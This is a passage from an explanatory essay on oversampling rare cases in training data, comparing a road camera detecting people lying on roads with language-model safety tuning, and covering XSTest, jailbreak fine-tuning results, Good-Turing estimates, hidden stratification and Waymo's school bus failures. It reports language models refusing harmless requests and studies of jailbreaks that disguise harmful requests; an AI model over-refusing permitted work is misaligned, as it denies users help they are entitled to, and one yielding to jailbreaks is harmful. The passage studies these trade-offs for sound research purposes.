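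The frames used for tuning have to follow the operating distribution. On a tuning set with 100 person frames and only 100 ordinary ones, the network with w = 9,999 would raise 0.6 false alarms on average. It would look like the best of the five under either view of the harms, because the set has too few ordinary frames to show how many false alarms it would raise in operation.

Even with a million representative frames, a developer who already oversamples heavily can measure the increase in false alarms from further oversampling much better than the reduction in misses. The difference between 2,120 and 6,120 false alarms is clear, but the difference between 6 and 5 misses is a single frame. If the 100 frames that show a person come from 20 encounters, each encounter supplies five frames on average, so even the drop from 10 misses to 6 could be due to one encounter.

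### Harmful answers and needless refusals

The most detailed experiments on how far to skew the data come from language models. Few users ask language models for anything dangerous, but developers fine-tune them on many examples of refusing dangerous requests. In this setting, a miss is a harmful answer, and a false alarm is the refusal of a harmless request, known as over-refusal.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind. They took 20,000 general instructions with answers and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, so the safety share ranged from 0.5% to 9.1%. The safety examples came from people's attempts to provoke harmful output, paired with safe responses from GPT-3.5, most of them refusals. The team fine-tuned three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

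Without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model responded unsafely to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness, as scored by a separate model, began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, was 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

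The extra safety data made the model's responses worse only on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" With 2,000 safety examples, the model responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 such prompts. A developer who checked only the general benchmarks would have missed this problem.

Those 50 prompts came from an early version of the test described in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The full version has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, violent meaning, another uses figures of speech, and another asks about crimes in video games. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by minimally editing safe ones, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". These help identify models that avoid over-refusal only by answering everything. The researchers read each response and classified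 it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which includes responses that refuse and then answer anyway.

The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts in XSTest and partially refused another 21.6%. Removing its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, lowered these figures to 14% and 15.6%, so the training data were not the only cause. XSTest consists entirely of prompts chosen to be confusing, so the 38% does not measure how often the model would refuse everyday requests. A developer deciding how far to skew the data needs refusal rates for both confusing and ordinary requests.

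*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's model learned to refuse to write offensive content once training used 50% of the available safety data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes experiments to find the best ratio of adversarial, ordinary and borderline examples (harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones). The 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter ones, so Meta used different mixes for different sizes.

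### Recent experiments on the share of safety data

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, went well beyond the range that Bianchi and colleagues tested. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 general examples and between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. In one version, the response in each safety example was only a refusal, such as "I can't help with that," and in another it was only an explanation of why the request was harmful. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on a standard set of harmful requests and the safe prompts from XSTest.

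| Safety examples (share) | Harmful requests answered, bare refusals | Safe prompts answered, bare refusals | Harmful requests answered, reasons only | Safe prompts answered, reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (20%) | 3% | 48% | 2% | 71% |
| 512 (33%) | 0% | 32% | 2% | 75% |
| 1,024 (50%) | 1% | 24% | 3% | 71% |
| 2,048 (67%) | 1% | 16% | 2% | 70% |

The smallest set of bare refusals had already nearly eliminated harmful answers, so adding the remaining 1,792 examples brought almost no benefit while the model refused more and more harmless requests. The same happened in the other three models, though less steeply. Mistral-7B, for example, went from answering 56% of the safe prompts to 41%.

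Training on reasons made the curve much flatter. Kim and Kim's explanation is that the same refusal follows every dangerous request, so the model can learn to give it in response to alarming words, whereas a reason has to fit the request. But the other three models still lost 7 to 11 percentage points of compliance on safe prompts as the dose grew. On a second set of harmful requests, models trained on reasons often answered slightly more of them.

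Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied the share of general data instead. They discovered its effect by accident while aligning a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They had greatly increased the number of refusals but kept 200 general examples, so the general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled to 50%. In a controlled follow-up, they used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers throughout and varied the general share from 10% to 60% of the total.

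Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as general data increased from 10% to 50% of the training mix, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The model refused every harmful test request with up to 30% general data, and between 87.5% and 93.8% with more. The broad pattern is plausible, but the details are too uncertain to use. There were only 34 harmless and 16 harmful test prompts, so the rise at 60% amounts to two prompts and the changes in safety to one or two. Each mix had only one training run. The largest mix also had more than twice as many examples as the smallest, so training length probably changed along with the proportions.

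Menezes and colleagues recommend 40% general data because it has the best harmonic mean of the two success rates. This mean treats the two rates the same and does not account for how often each kind of request occurs or how much harm each kind of error does. A developer who has stated how harmful each error is could reasonably choose 30%, where the model refused all the harmful requests, or 50%, where it refused the fewest harmless ones.

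More safety data can also make a model less safe. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuning a finished chat model for a task such as mathematics, which can weaken its refusals. When Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on seven tasks without safety data, harmful requests succeeded 20% of the time on average. Adding 1% of randomly chosen examples from a safety dataset called BeaverTails raised this to 59%. Adding the same amount from another dataset, Aegis, instead lowered it to 7.5%.

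Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy examples in BeaverTails. When they selected only refusals of harmful requests, favouring those where the model's own answer was least like a refusal, 1% from BeaverTails lowered the success rate to 14%. In further tests of different proportions, better safety generally came with more over-refusal, and larger amounts of Aegis data sometimes made safety worse again. A proportion that works for one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the right proportion for another.

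All these experiments concern fine-tuning. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) adds safety data earlier, when the model learns from general text, but it compares kinds of data, not amounts. Rewriting unsafe text in a more responsible form lowered the success rate of harmful requests, measured after later fine-tuning on mathematics, from 38.8% to 33.6%. Adding refusals lowered it further. Finding where those gains level off would require a separate experiment that varies the share of each kind.

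### Contrasting harmless examples

The trouble may be that models see too few harmless examples that resemble the dangerous ones, rather than too many dangerous ones, as Bianchi and colleagues suspected in 2023. If every training prompt containing "kill" is paired with a refusal, training doesn't push the model to distinguish harmful uses of the word from harmless ones.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested the idea with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 models on jailbreaks that had sometimes worked on them, paired with safe responses. They then repeated the training with the same jailbreaks in the same order, alternating with an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

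| Training | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half of the jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest half, plus look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, plus look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training only on jailbreaks made the model refuse nearly a third of plain requests, as well as confusing ones. Fine-tuning on the same number of plain harmless prompts barely changed the refusal rate on plain requests, which rules out fine-tuning itself as the cause. Including look-alikes in the training data undid more than half of the damage on plain requests, but the model was still much more likely to refuse them than before fine-tuning. The 3-billion-parameter model originally refused 14–22% of look-alikes. This rose to 90–94% after training only on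 jailbreaks, and was 52–72% when the training data included look-alikes.

We can also use the figures to estimate how many extra refusals it takes to prevent one harmful answer. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are jailbreaks and the rest are plain and harmless. Training with the hardest jailbreaks and look-alikes prevents about six harmful answers and causes 9,800 extra refusals, or roughly 1,500 for each harmful answer prevented. Leaving out the look-alikes prevents three more harmful answers but causes another 17,700 refusals, or 5,900 each. That might be justified if the harmful answers would help somebody build a weapon, but surely not if they were insults.

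Other work suggests that a few targeted examples can do more than many general ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the harmless parts of harmful prompts that a model learns to associate with refusal, and builds harmless prompts around them. In one comparison on Llama 2, 248 such prompts kept refusals of harmless requests much lower than about 22,000 general examples did. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses two kinds of contrasting examples, and each seems to help mostly with requests that resemble it. Harmless counterparts of particular harmful prompts mainly reduced false refusals on similar pairs, while a broader set of dangerous-sounding prompts helped with dangerous-sounding requests.

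Contrasting cases may even need to appear within the same input. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) trains models to handle documents that contain both harmful and useful instructions. Models trained only on harmful instructions rejected them most reliably, but this training destroyed compliance with useful ones. The paper concludes that models learn to judge each instruction separately only when both kinds appear in the same document.

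Developers have started to include contrasting cases in their standard training mixes. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), half the prompts for reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example answers) are harmful, a far larger share than in normal use. A tenth of the harmless half comes from a collection designed to provoke over-refusal.

When inputs are ambiguous, repeating contrasting examples as often as the rare cases cancels the oversampling. With w = 100, an ideal model gives a score of 0.5 to the dark shape at the edge of the headlight beam. If the developer also draws each matching frame of a rubbish bag 100 times as a contrast, the score falls back to 1/101 and the alarm does not sound. A similar effect might partly explain the increase in successful jailbreaks when Gupta and colleagues added look-alikes, though they did not test this.

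Contrasting examples can improve the trade-off itself only if the input contains information that distinguishes the two cases. "Kill a Python process" and "kill a person" are worded differently. A daylight image also shows the difference between a person and a bag, but at the edge of the headlights the sensor may not capture it.

### From refusals to emergency stops

The curve should have the same general shape for the camera, because that shape results from flagging the most probable cases first. Bronstein and colleagues' driving experiments fit this pattern. Agents trained on the hardest tenth of the data had fewer collisions but made less progress.

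The proportions should not carry over from chatbots to the camera. Before fine-tuning, a language model has already read a great deal about poisons and burglary, so a few hundred refusals mainly teach it how to respond to something it can recognise. The camera's model has to learn what people lying on a road look like from 20 encounters. A finding that 3% safety data is enough for a chatbot is therefore no reason to expect a similar result from making 3% of the camera's frames rare cases.

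The tolerable rate of false alarms is also much lower for a camera than for a chatbot. A chatbot that refuses 5% of plain requests is irritating. A camera that processes ten frames a second sees 36,000 frames an hour, so the same rate would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. Even the network trained with w = 100 in the invented results, which had 520 false alarms per million frames, would raise about 19 an hour. Requiring an alarm in several successive frames would remove some of these, but a bag that resembles a person in one frame will probably resemble one in the next. The developer should therefore count unnecessary stops per hour or per kilometre instead of frames, and weigh those stops against missed encounters.

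A person whose harmless request is refused can usually rephrase it or look elsewhere, but an unnecessary emergency stop is over before anyone can correct it, and the car behind may not stop in time. A developer who treats all stops as equally harmful may choose a w that is too low for quiet streets and too high for motorways. A better approach is to find a network with a good trade-off and vary the threshold with speed and traffic. A gentler response to weak evidence, such as slowing down while the camera collects more frames, would also make false alarms less harmful.

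Contrasting examples also suit the camera where its images are clear enough. For models that locate objects in images, *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a mix of harmful requests to refuse, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary examples that preserve the ability to locate objects. The camera's equivalent would be people on the road; bags, coats and shadows in similar places; and ordinary traffic. If all 20 encounters happened under street lamps, the contrasting frames should include street lamps too, so that a lamp is no longer a useful clue that a person is present. New recordings of bags would be better than repeated ones because they show the network more of the ways a bag can differ from a person.

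Kim and Kim's result on reasons suggests another experiment. A yes-or-no label, like a bare refusal, is the same for every person on the road. If the network also had to outline the person, street lamps would help it much less in producing the right answer. This might flatten the camera's curve. That is untested here, but the developer could find out by training both versions at each value of w and comparing unnecessary stops at an equal number of missed encounters.

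## Why repeated rare cases do not show how rare events vary

Whichever value of w the camera's developer chooses, the network learns what people lying on the road look like from the same 20 encounters. It may flag every one of those people and still miss the next one. The reasoning behind this concern runs as follows:

1. The car's safety depends on the people it will come across in future, not on those in the recordings.
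2. Future encounters will differ from the recorded ones in posture, clothing, light, surroundings and other respects.
3. Repeating a frame adds none of these differences.
4. Good results on repeated frames therefore need not carry over to future encounters.

Repeating recorded cases adds no information about how such cases vary. Suppose all 20 encounters happened under street lamps. One rule flags a human shape lying flat, and another flags such a shape only under a street lamp. If both rules give the right answer on every recorded frame, they have the same loss whether w is 1, 100 or 9,999. No value of w gives the better rule a lower loss, because the two rules disagree only on frames the developer doesn't have, such as a person lying on an unlit country road.

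A network trained on repeated cases may still learn a rule that works in new ones, for instance because it already recognises people in many kinds of light. So the developer has to find out how often future encounters will differ in important ways from the recorded ones, and how well the network performs when they do.

### Counting encounters instead of frames

Frames from one encounter resemble each other, so a second frame tells the developer less than the first did. Suppose each encounter has five frames, and the network's errors on any two of them have a correlation of 0.8. (At 1 the errors would always be the same, and at 0 they would be unrelated.) The variance of a sum of five such errors consists of five variances and 20 covariances, each 0.8 times a variance. That makes 21 units instead of the 5 that independent frames would give, or 4.2 times as much. In general, for n frames in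 groups of m with correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 23.8

The camera's 100 rare frames therefore measure the network's average error about as precisely as 24 frames from 24 separate encounters would.

Longer recordings hardly help. With 50 frames per encounter, the developer would have 1,000 rare frames, equivalent to 24.9 independent ones, and no number of frames from these 20 encounters can be equivalent to more than 20 / 0.8 = 25. A few new encounters with a single frame each would help more. Repeating frames adds no information, so the 10,000 draws with w = 100 are still equivalent to 24 independent frames. Treating them as 10,000 independent frames would make the error estimate seem about 20 times as precise as it is.

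The correlation between frames from one encounter also depends on what the developer wants to learn. The distance to the person changes from frame to frame as the car approaches. The person's clothes stay the same, so the correlation for clothes is 1, and the 100 frames provide exactly as much information about clothes as 20 independent frames.

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, use a similar name for a different quantity, which they distinguish from the statistical one. They imagine that a class has N distinct prototypes, and that near-copies and simple edits of an image all count as the same prototype. As samples accumulate, a new one is more and more likely to match an old one. The expected number of distinct prototypes among n random samples is

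E = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), where β = (N − 1) / N

To set training weights, they divide the loss on each example by the effective number for its class. The common class therefore gets a smaller weight, but not as small as exact balance would require. The table applies this to the camera, and its last column shows how much more weight a rare frame gets than an ordinary one.

| Assumed N | E for 100 rare frames | E for 999,900 ordinary frames | Relative weight of a rare frame |
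|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24.6 | 25 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 95.2 | 1,000 | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | 99.5 | 10,000 | 100.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 632,000 | 6,321 |

An N of 10,000 gives almost exactly w = 100, but nobody knows the right N. Cui and colleagues found it difficult to set a separate N for each class, so they use one value for a whole dataset. The method still appears in recent work such as *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026), which describes it alongside other ways of weighting the loss.

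The formula also gives meaningless results for repeated frames, because it assumes that every sample is a fresh random draw from the class. Consecutive video frames violate the same assumption. With N = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the formula gives an effective number of almost 1,000, as though the developer had recorded nearly every kind of person on the road. Counting encounters instead, so that n = 20, gives 19.8.

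### Estimating how many types are still missing

Suppose the developer sorts the 20 encounters into types, such as "adult on their back, lit road" or "child curled up beside a bicycle", and finds that 12 of them are the only one of their type. The Good-Turing estimate, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this count into a forecast:

share of future encounters of unseen types ≈ (types seen once) / (encounters) = 12 / 20 = 60%

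This works because comparing each encounter with the other 19 shows how often an encounter's type is new. For 12 of the 20, the type doesn't appear among the others. If the next encounter comes from the same source, its type should be new about as often.

The estimate is rough with so few encounters. Suppose the other eight form four pairs. A large-sample approximation to the standard error, with f₁ types seen once and f₂ seen twice, is

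√(f₁ + 2f₂ − f₁²/n) / n = √(12 + 8 − 7.2) / 20 = 0.18

That gives a 95% range of roughly 25% to 95%, and the formula is meant for samples larger than 20. The developer can reasonably conclude that unseen types are common, but can't tell whether they will make up a third of future encounters or nearly all of them.

The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. Unusual cases may cluster by date, weather, place or social event, according to *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), so encounters may not be independent. For example, three people asleep on one street after a festival would make that type of case look common. The distribution may also change. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update and every change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier driving experience.

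The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides the types. If posture alone defines a type, two of the 20 encounters might be unique, which gives an estimate of 10%. If clothing, light, weather and road surface count too, all 20 might be unique, which gives 100%. The developer should choose the types before counting, and distinguish them only by differences likely to affect the network.

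Counting frames instead of encounters would make the formula wrongly give 0%, because every encounter has several frames and so no type would appear only once.

An unseen type isn't always a missed person. If 60% of future encounters are of unseen types, the overall miss rate is

0.6 × (miss rate on unseen types) + 0.4 × (miss rate on familiar types)

With miss rates of 30% on unseen types and 5% on familiar types, the total miss rate is 20%. If oversampling lowered the rate on familiar types to 1% and changed nothing else, the total would fall only to 18.4%. Lowering the rate on unseen types to 10% instead would reduce the total to 8%.

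The developer can roughly estimate the more important number, the detection rate in new encounters, by leaving out each of the 12 unique encounters in turn, retraining, and checking whether the network flags the person in that encounter. All frames from the encounter must stay out of training. If the developer instead picked a fifth of the frames at random for testing, 99.8% of the rare test frames would have at least one frame from the same encounter in the training set, and the network could do well by memorizing the scene.

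### Groups that a label hides

Sorting encounters into types only works if somebody knows which differences matter. Ashmore and colleagues describe small disjuncts, which are small, isolated regions of the input space that contain a single class. For the camera, one might be a person almost entirely under a blanket, and another a person whose legs stick out from beneath a parked car. They have the same label as the other rare frames but don't look like them or each other. With w = 100, a disjunct with one encounter gets 500 draws and a group of ten similar encounters gets 5,000, so the disjunct remains a small minority within the rare class. Expert knowledge and searches for single-class regions can help find small disjuncts, but Ashmore and colleagues list finding them as an open problem.

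Medicine has good measurements of how such groups can affect a model. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use "hidden stratification" to mean unrecognised groups of cases within one label. They studied a network that detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

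| Patients with a collapsed lung | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a drain. The network was therefore much worse at finding untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis, than treated ones. If the training set had similar proportions, repeating every collapsed lung 100 times would strengthen the network's reliance on the drain as a shortcut, because 80% of the copies would still show one.

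The same team examined a model that found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. It found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which occur in the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of 38 subtle ones. About seven of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

Rarity alone doesn't explain these gaps. In a set of limb X-rays, only 11% of the abnormal cases showed metal hardware, yet the model distinguished these from normal images better than it did abnormal cases overall (an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.91). Degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, but its AUROC was only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels identified only 60% of cases. A rare group that looks distinctive may need no extra examples, while a larger group with subtle signs and poor labels may need better labels rather than repetition.

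Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding hidden groups. Experts can list and label them in advance, but they may leave some out. A reviewer can look for patterns in the errors, which is how the chest drain group was found, but rare patterns are easy to overlook. Software can also group images by the network's internal features. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few. On the limb X-rays, the groups hardly differed.

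*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups that matter clinically don't always match the information developers have about each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that comparing patients by recorded attributes such as age or sex can miss differences in performance, which may depend on an unrecorded property of the image. It also explains that grouping images by a network's internal features can fail because training encourages networks to ignore variation that seems irrelevant, so the features may no longer contain the difference.

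### Ordinary conditions in new combinations

An encounter can be new even if everything in it is familiar. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which explains how to build a safety argument for a learned component, give the example of a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion (how much of the sign something covers), there are

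43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856

combinations. A systematic check might find, for instance, that the data include no half-covered 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, and ask developers to show which areas are incomplete and why this is acceptable.

The camera has fewer conditions but far fewer rare examples. Five postures, four kinds of light, four kinds of weather and three kinds of clothing give 240 combinations, of which 20 encounters can cover at most 20, or 8%. Difficult combinations are especially likely to be missing. Suppose dark clothing, heavy rain and an unlit road each occur in one encounter in five, independently of one another. All three then coincide in one encounter in 125, and there is only a 15% chance that any of the 20 recorded encounters includes them. (In reality the conditions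 aren't independent, which can make a particular combination more or less common.)

Developers can also fix a recorded failure without fixing the problem it represents. Hawkins and colleagues point out that adding a failing example to the training set may produce a model that handles that example but not the wider class of failures. Repeating the example more often puts more weight on getting that particular one right.

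### When familiar features are enough

The camera's task may be easier than the count of 240 combinations suggests. A network could not learn every combination separately from 20 encounters. If it learns each condition separately, however, it has only 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 16 things to learn, and 20 encounters could include them all. Counted this way, the road-sign system has 65 conditions to learn instead of 16,856 combinations. The camera's network can also learn about rain, darkness and clothing from ordinary frames of people standing up, so it may need the rare frames only to learn that a person can be horizontal.

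This is the best objection to the whole argument, and it has empirical support. Cui and colleagues cite several methods that transfer learning from common classes to rare ones. In the *A-Eye* experiments, most of the improvement on pedestrians in dangerous scenes came from adding more examples of ordinary pedestrians. In *OpenLongTail*, a model apparently fine-tuned on random driving did almost as well on rare events as one fine-tuned on rare events. Models evidently learn a good deal from common data that helps them in rare situations.

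This can fail for several reasons, one of which is that the common data may lack a feature. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. People and yellow objects were both common in the data, but people wearing yellow were not.

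The way objects are combined can also change the correct response. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. In the first scene, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. In the second, it should remain stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so a model that recognises all three still has to learn what their arrangement means.

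Conditions may also interact physically. The network may detect dark clothing in daylight and pale clothing at night, but a dark coat on wet, unlit asphalt may be almost invisible in the image. The network may also have an easier rule available, as the lung network did with the chest drains. That network could in principle have learned the signs of a collapsed lung and applied them to patients without drains, but a drain was a simpler clue for most of its cases.

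So the objection limits the argument but doesn't defeat it. Repetition can help the network connect "horizontal" with "person", particularly when training is short, and that connection may carry over to many unseen combinations. But if all 20 encounters involve adults under street lamps, we can't tell from them whether it carries over to a child in a snowsuit on an unlit road. Leaving one type of case out of training at a time tests this directly, because a network that combines familiar features should do nearly as well on the missing type as on the others.

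### Many hazards that each almost never happen

So far the developer has had to deal with only one kind of hazard, but a complete driving system encounters many. The value of correcting them one by one depends on how their frequencies are distributed. Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving car safety, illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car encounters an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average.

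| | Few types of surprise | Many types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Types seen in 1 billion test miles | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing all those seen | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

In the world with many types, the developer fixes about 1,000 problems and improves safety by 1%. Koopman calls this a heavy tail: each rare event is very unlikely, but there are so many of them that their total risk stays large. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that in such a world, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe, and that the car also needs a way to detect surprises.

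The Good-Turing estimate could help a developer tell which of the two worlds in Koopman's example is the real one. Testing turns up about 1,000 surprises in either world. With 100 types, almost every type appears repeatedly, so the estimated share of unseen types is close to zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their type, so the estimate is about 99%. A developer who keeps finding problems that appear only once has evidence of a heavy tail long before finishing the billion miles.

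The example also assumes that each fix removes only one type of surprise, which is false if the objection about familiar features is correct. If each of the 1,000 fixes also removed 49 related types, 50,000 types would remain and the distance between surprises would double to two million miles. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but not a solution. How much a fix generalises therefore matters more than how well it works on the recorded case.

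### The school bus failures

A recent case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fix has generalised. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes driverless cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had turned off its red lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo said it had updated the software in all affected cars by 17 November 2025. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the school district in Austin, Texas, in December to review what the company called "data collection of various light patterns and conditions".

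In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Koopman uses the case to argue that retraining a system on an unusual situation may not fix how it behaves there, and speculates that bad behaviour is especially hard to remove from systems trained end to end.

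The case is consistent with a fix that worked on some school bus scenes and not on others, but it is poor evidence about oversampling. Waymo hasn't said how much of the update came from new training data, or whether it gave existing recordings more weight. The period after the update is also much longer than the part of the school year before it, so most incidents could fall after the update even if the rate had dropped. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to CBS News's *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo also says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

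Human error contributed to at least one failure. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). More training data for the car would not have prevented the assistant's mistake. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined a probable cause for the Austin incidents.

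### Which events get recorded

Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations and the district passed them to the police. A district without such cameras might report no violations even if just as many occurred. Any count of rare events depends on who could notice them.

The effect on the camera's training set could be large. Suppose half of all people lying on roads wear dark clothes at night and the other half are easy to see. The recording system saves a clip only when an existing detector reacts, which happens for 90% of the visible people and 20% of the others. The share of dark encounters among the saved clips is then

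0.2 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 18%

instead of 50%. Repeating every clip 100 times leaves it at 18%. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't reveal the problem either, because it forecasts the next encounter that the system will save, not the next one on the road.

Staged recordings have a different gap. Ashmore and colleagues mention that data from volunteers often come mainly from people between 20 and 40, and few parents would let a toddler take part in a staged road hazard. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast-moving car, an obvious safety concern that a developer cannot practicably record. The most dangerous cases are often the hardest to collect, so a training set can have plenty of rare frames that mostly show milder cases.

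The developer can look for such gaps by comparing the clips with records that don't depend on the camera, such as police or hospital reports of people struck while lying in the road. If half of the reports describe dark clothes at night but only 18% of the clips do, repeating the dark clips about 4.5 times as often as the others would match the proportion in the reports. Repetition wouldn't add any new dark encounters, and the developer can't repeat a type of encounter that appears in the reports but in none of the clips.

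## Whether synthetic rare cases add the missing variety

Some types of encounter, such as a child lying on an unlit road, may be missing from the camera's recordings and too dangerous to stage. Ashmore and colleagues list danger, cost and delay as reasons for augmentation, which means adding artificial samples to the collected ones. Any new variety in those samples comes from the designer, the recordings themselves, the makers of a simulator or the data used to train a generative model, depending on the method.

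### Changing recorded images

The simplest methods transform existing images in ways the designer already understands. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a cancer classifier that must handle chest X-rays tilted by up to 15 degrees. The developer rotates each X-ray in one-degree steps, which gives 30 more images if the tilt can go either way. The classifier learns that tilt doesn't matter, but all 31 images show the same tumour.

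The camera's developer could similarly crop or darken the rare frames. But darkening a frame lit by a street lamp doesn't move the shadows, so the result doesn't show how a person looks in a car's headlights.

### Interpolating between recorded cases

To create a new case, SMOTE describes each recorded case as a list of numbers, takes a rare case a and one of its nearest rare neighbours b, and picks a random number u between 0 and 1:

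new case = a + u × (b − a)

Suppose two numbers describe each person on the road: the brightness of their clothes from 0 to 100, and the visible length of their body in metres. One encounter shows a child in dark clothes, (20, 1.0), and another an adult in pale clothes, (80, 1.8). With u = 0.25, the new case is

(20 + 0.25 × 60, 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.8) = (35, 1.2)

Every other value of u gives a point on the straight line between the two people. SMOTE therefore can't produce an adult in dark clothes, (20, 1.8), from this pair, although the recordings contain both an adult and dark clothes. It can't produce clothes darker than 20 either. If a third number shows whether a street lamp is present and equals 1 in every encounter, it will equal 1 in every new case, since 1 + u × (1 − 1) = 1. More encounters would give more lines, but every number in a new case would still fall within its recorded range.

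The line can also cross the wrong territory. Its midpoint is (50, 1.4), which might be typical of a rubbish bag, and SMOTE would label it as a person. (SMOTE is meant for tables of measurements. Averaging the pixels of two photographs would just give a double exposure.)

### How much interpolation helps

Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, tested SMOTE, three related methods and plain repetition on 73 imbalanced datasets. They left out 48 datasets on which a strong classifier was already almost perfect. They trained each of seven classifiers on 60% of the data, chose settings on 20% and tested on the rest, and repeated this seven times with different splits. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the classifiers. CatBoost, like XGBoost, combines many decision trees.

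| Classifier | Original data | Rare cases repeated | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.804 |
| Decision tree | 0.790 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.880 |
| CatBoost | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.887 |

The difference between the last two columns measures what the interpolated cases add beyond a larger share of rare ones. It was between 0.002 and 0.019 across all seven classifiers. The neural network improved a great deal with balancing, but nearly all of that improvement came from repeating rare cases. CatBoost gained nothing from balancing but still performed best of the seven.

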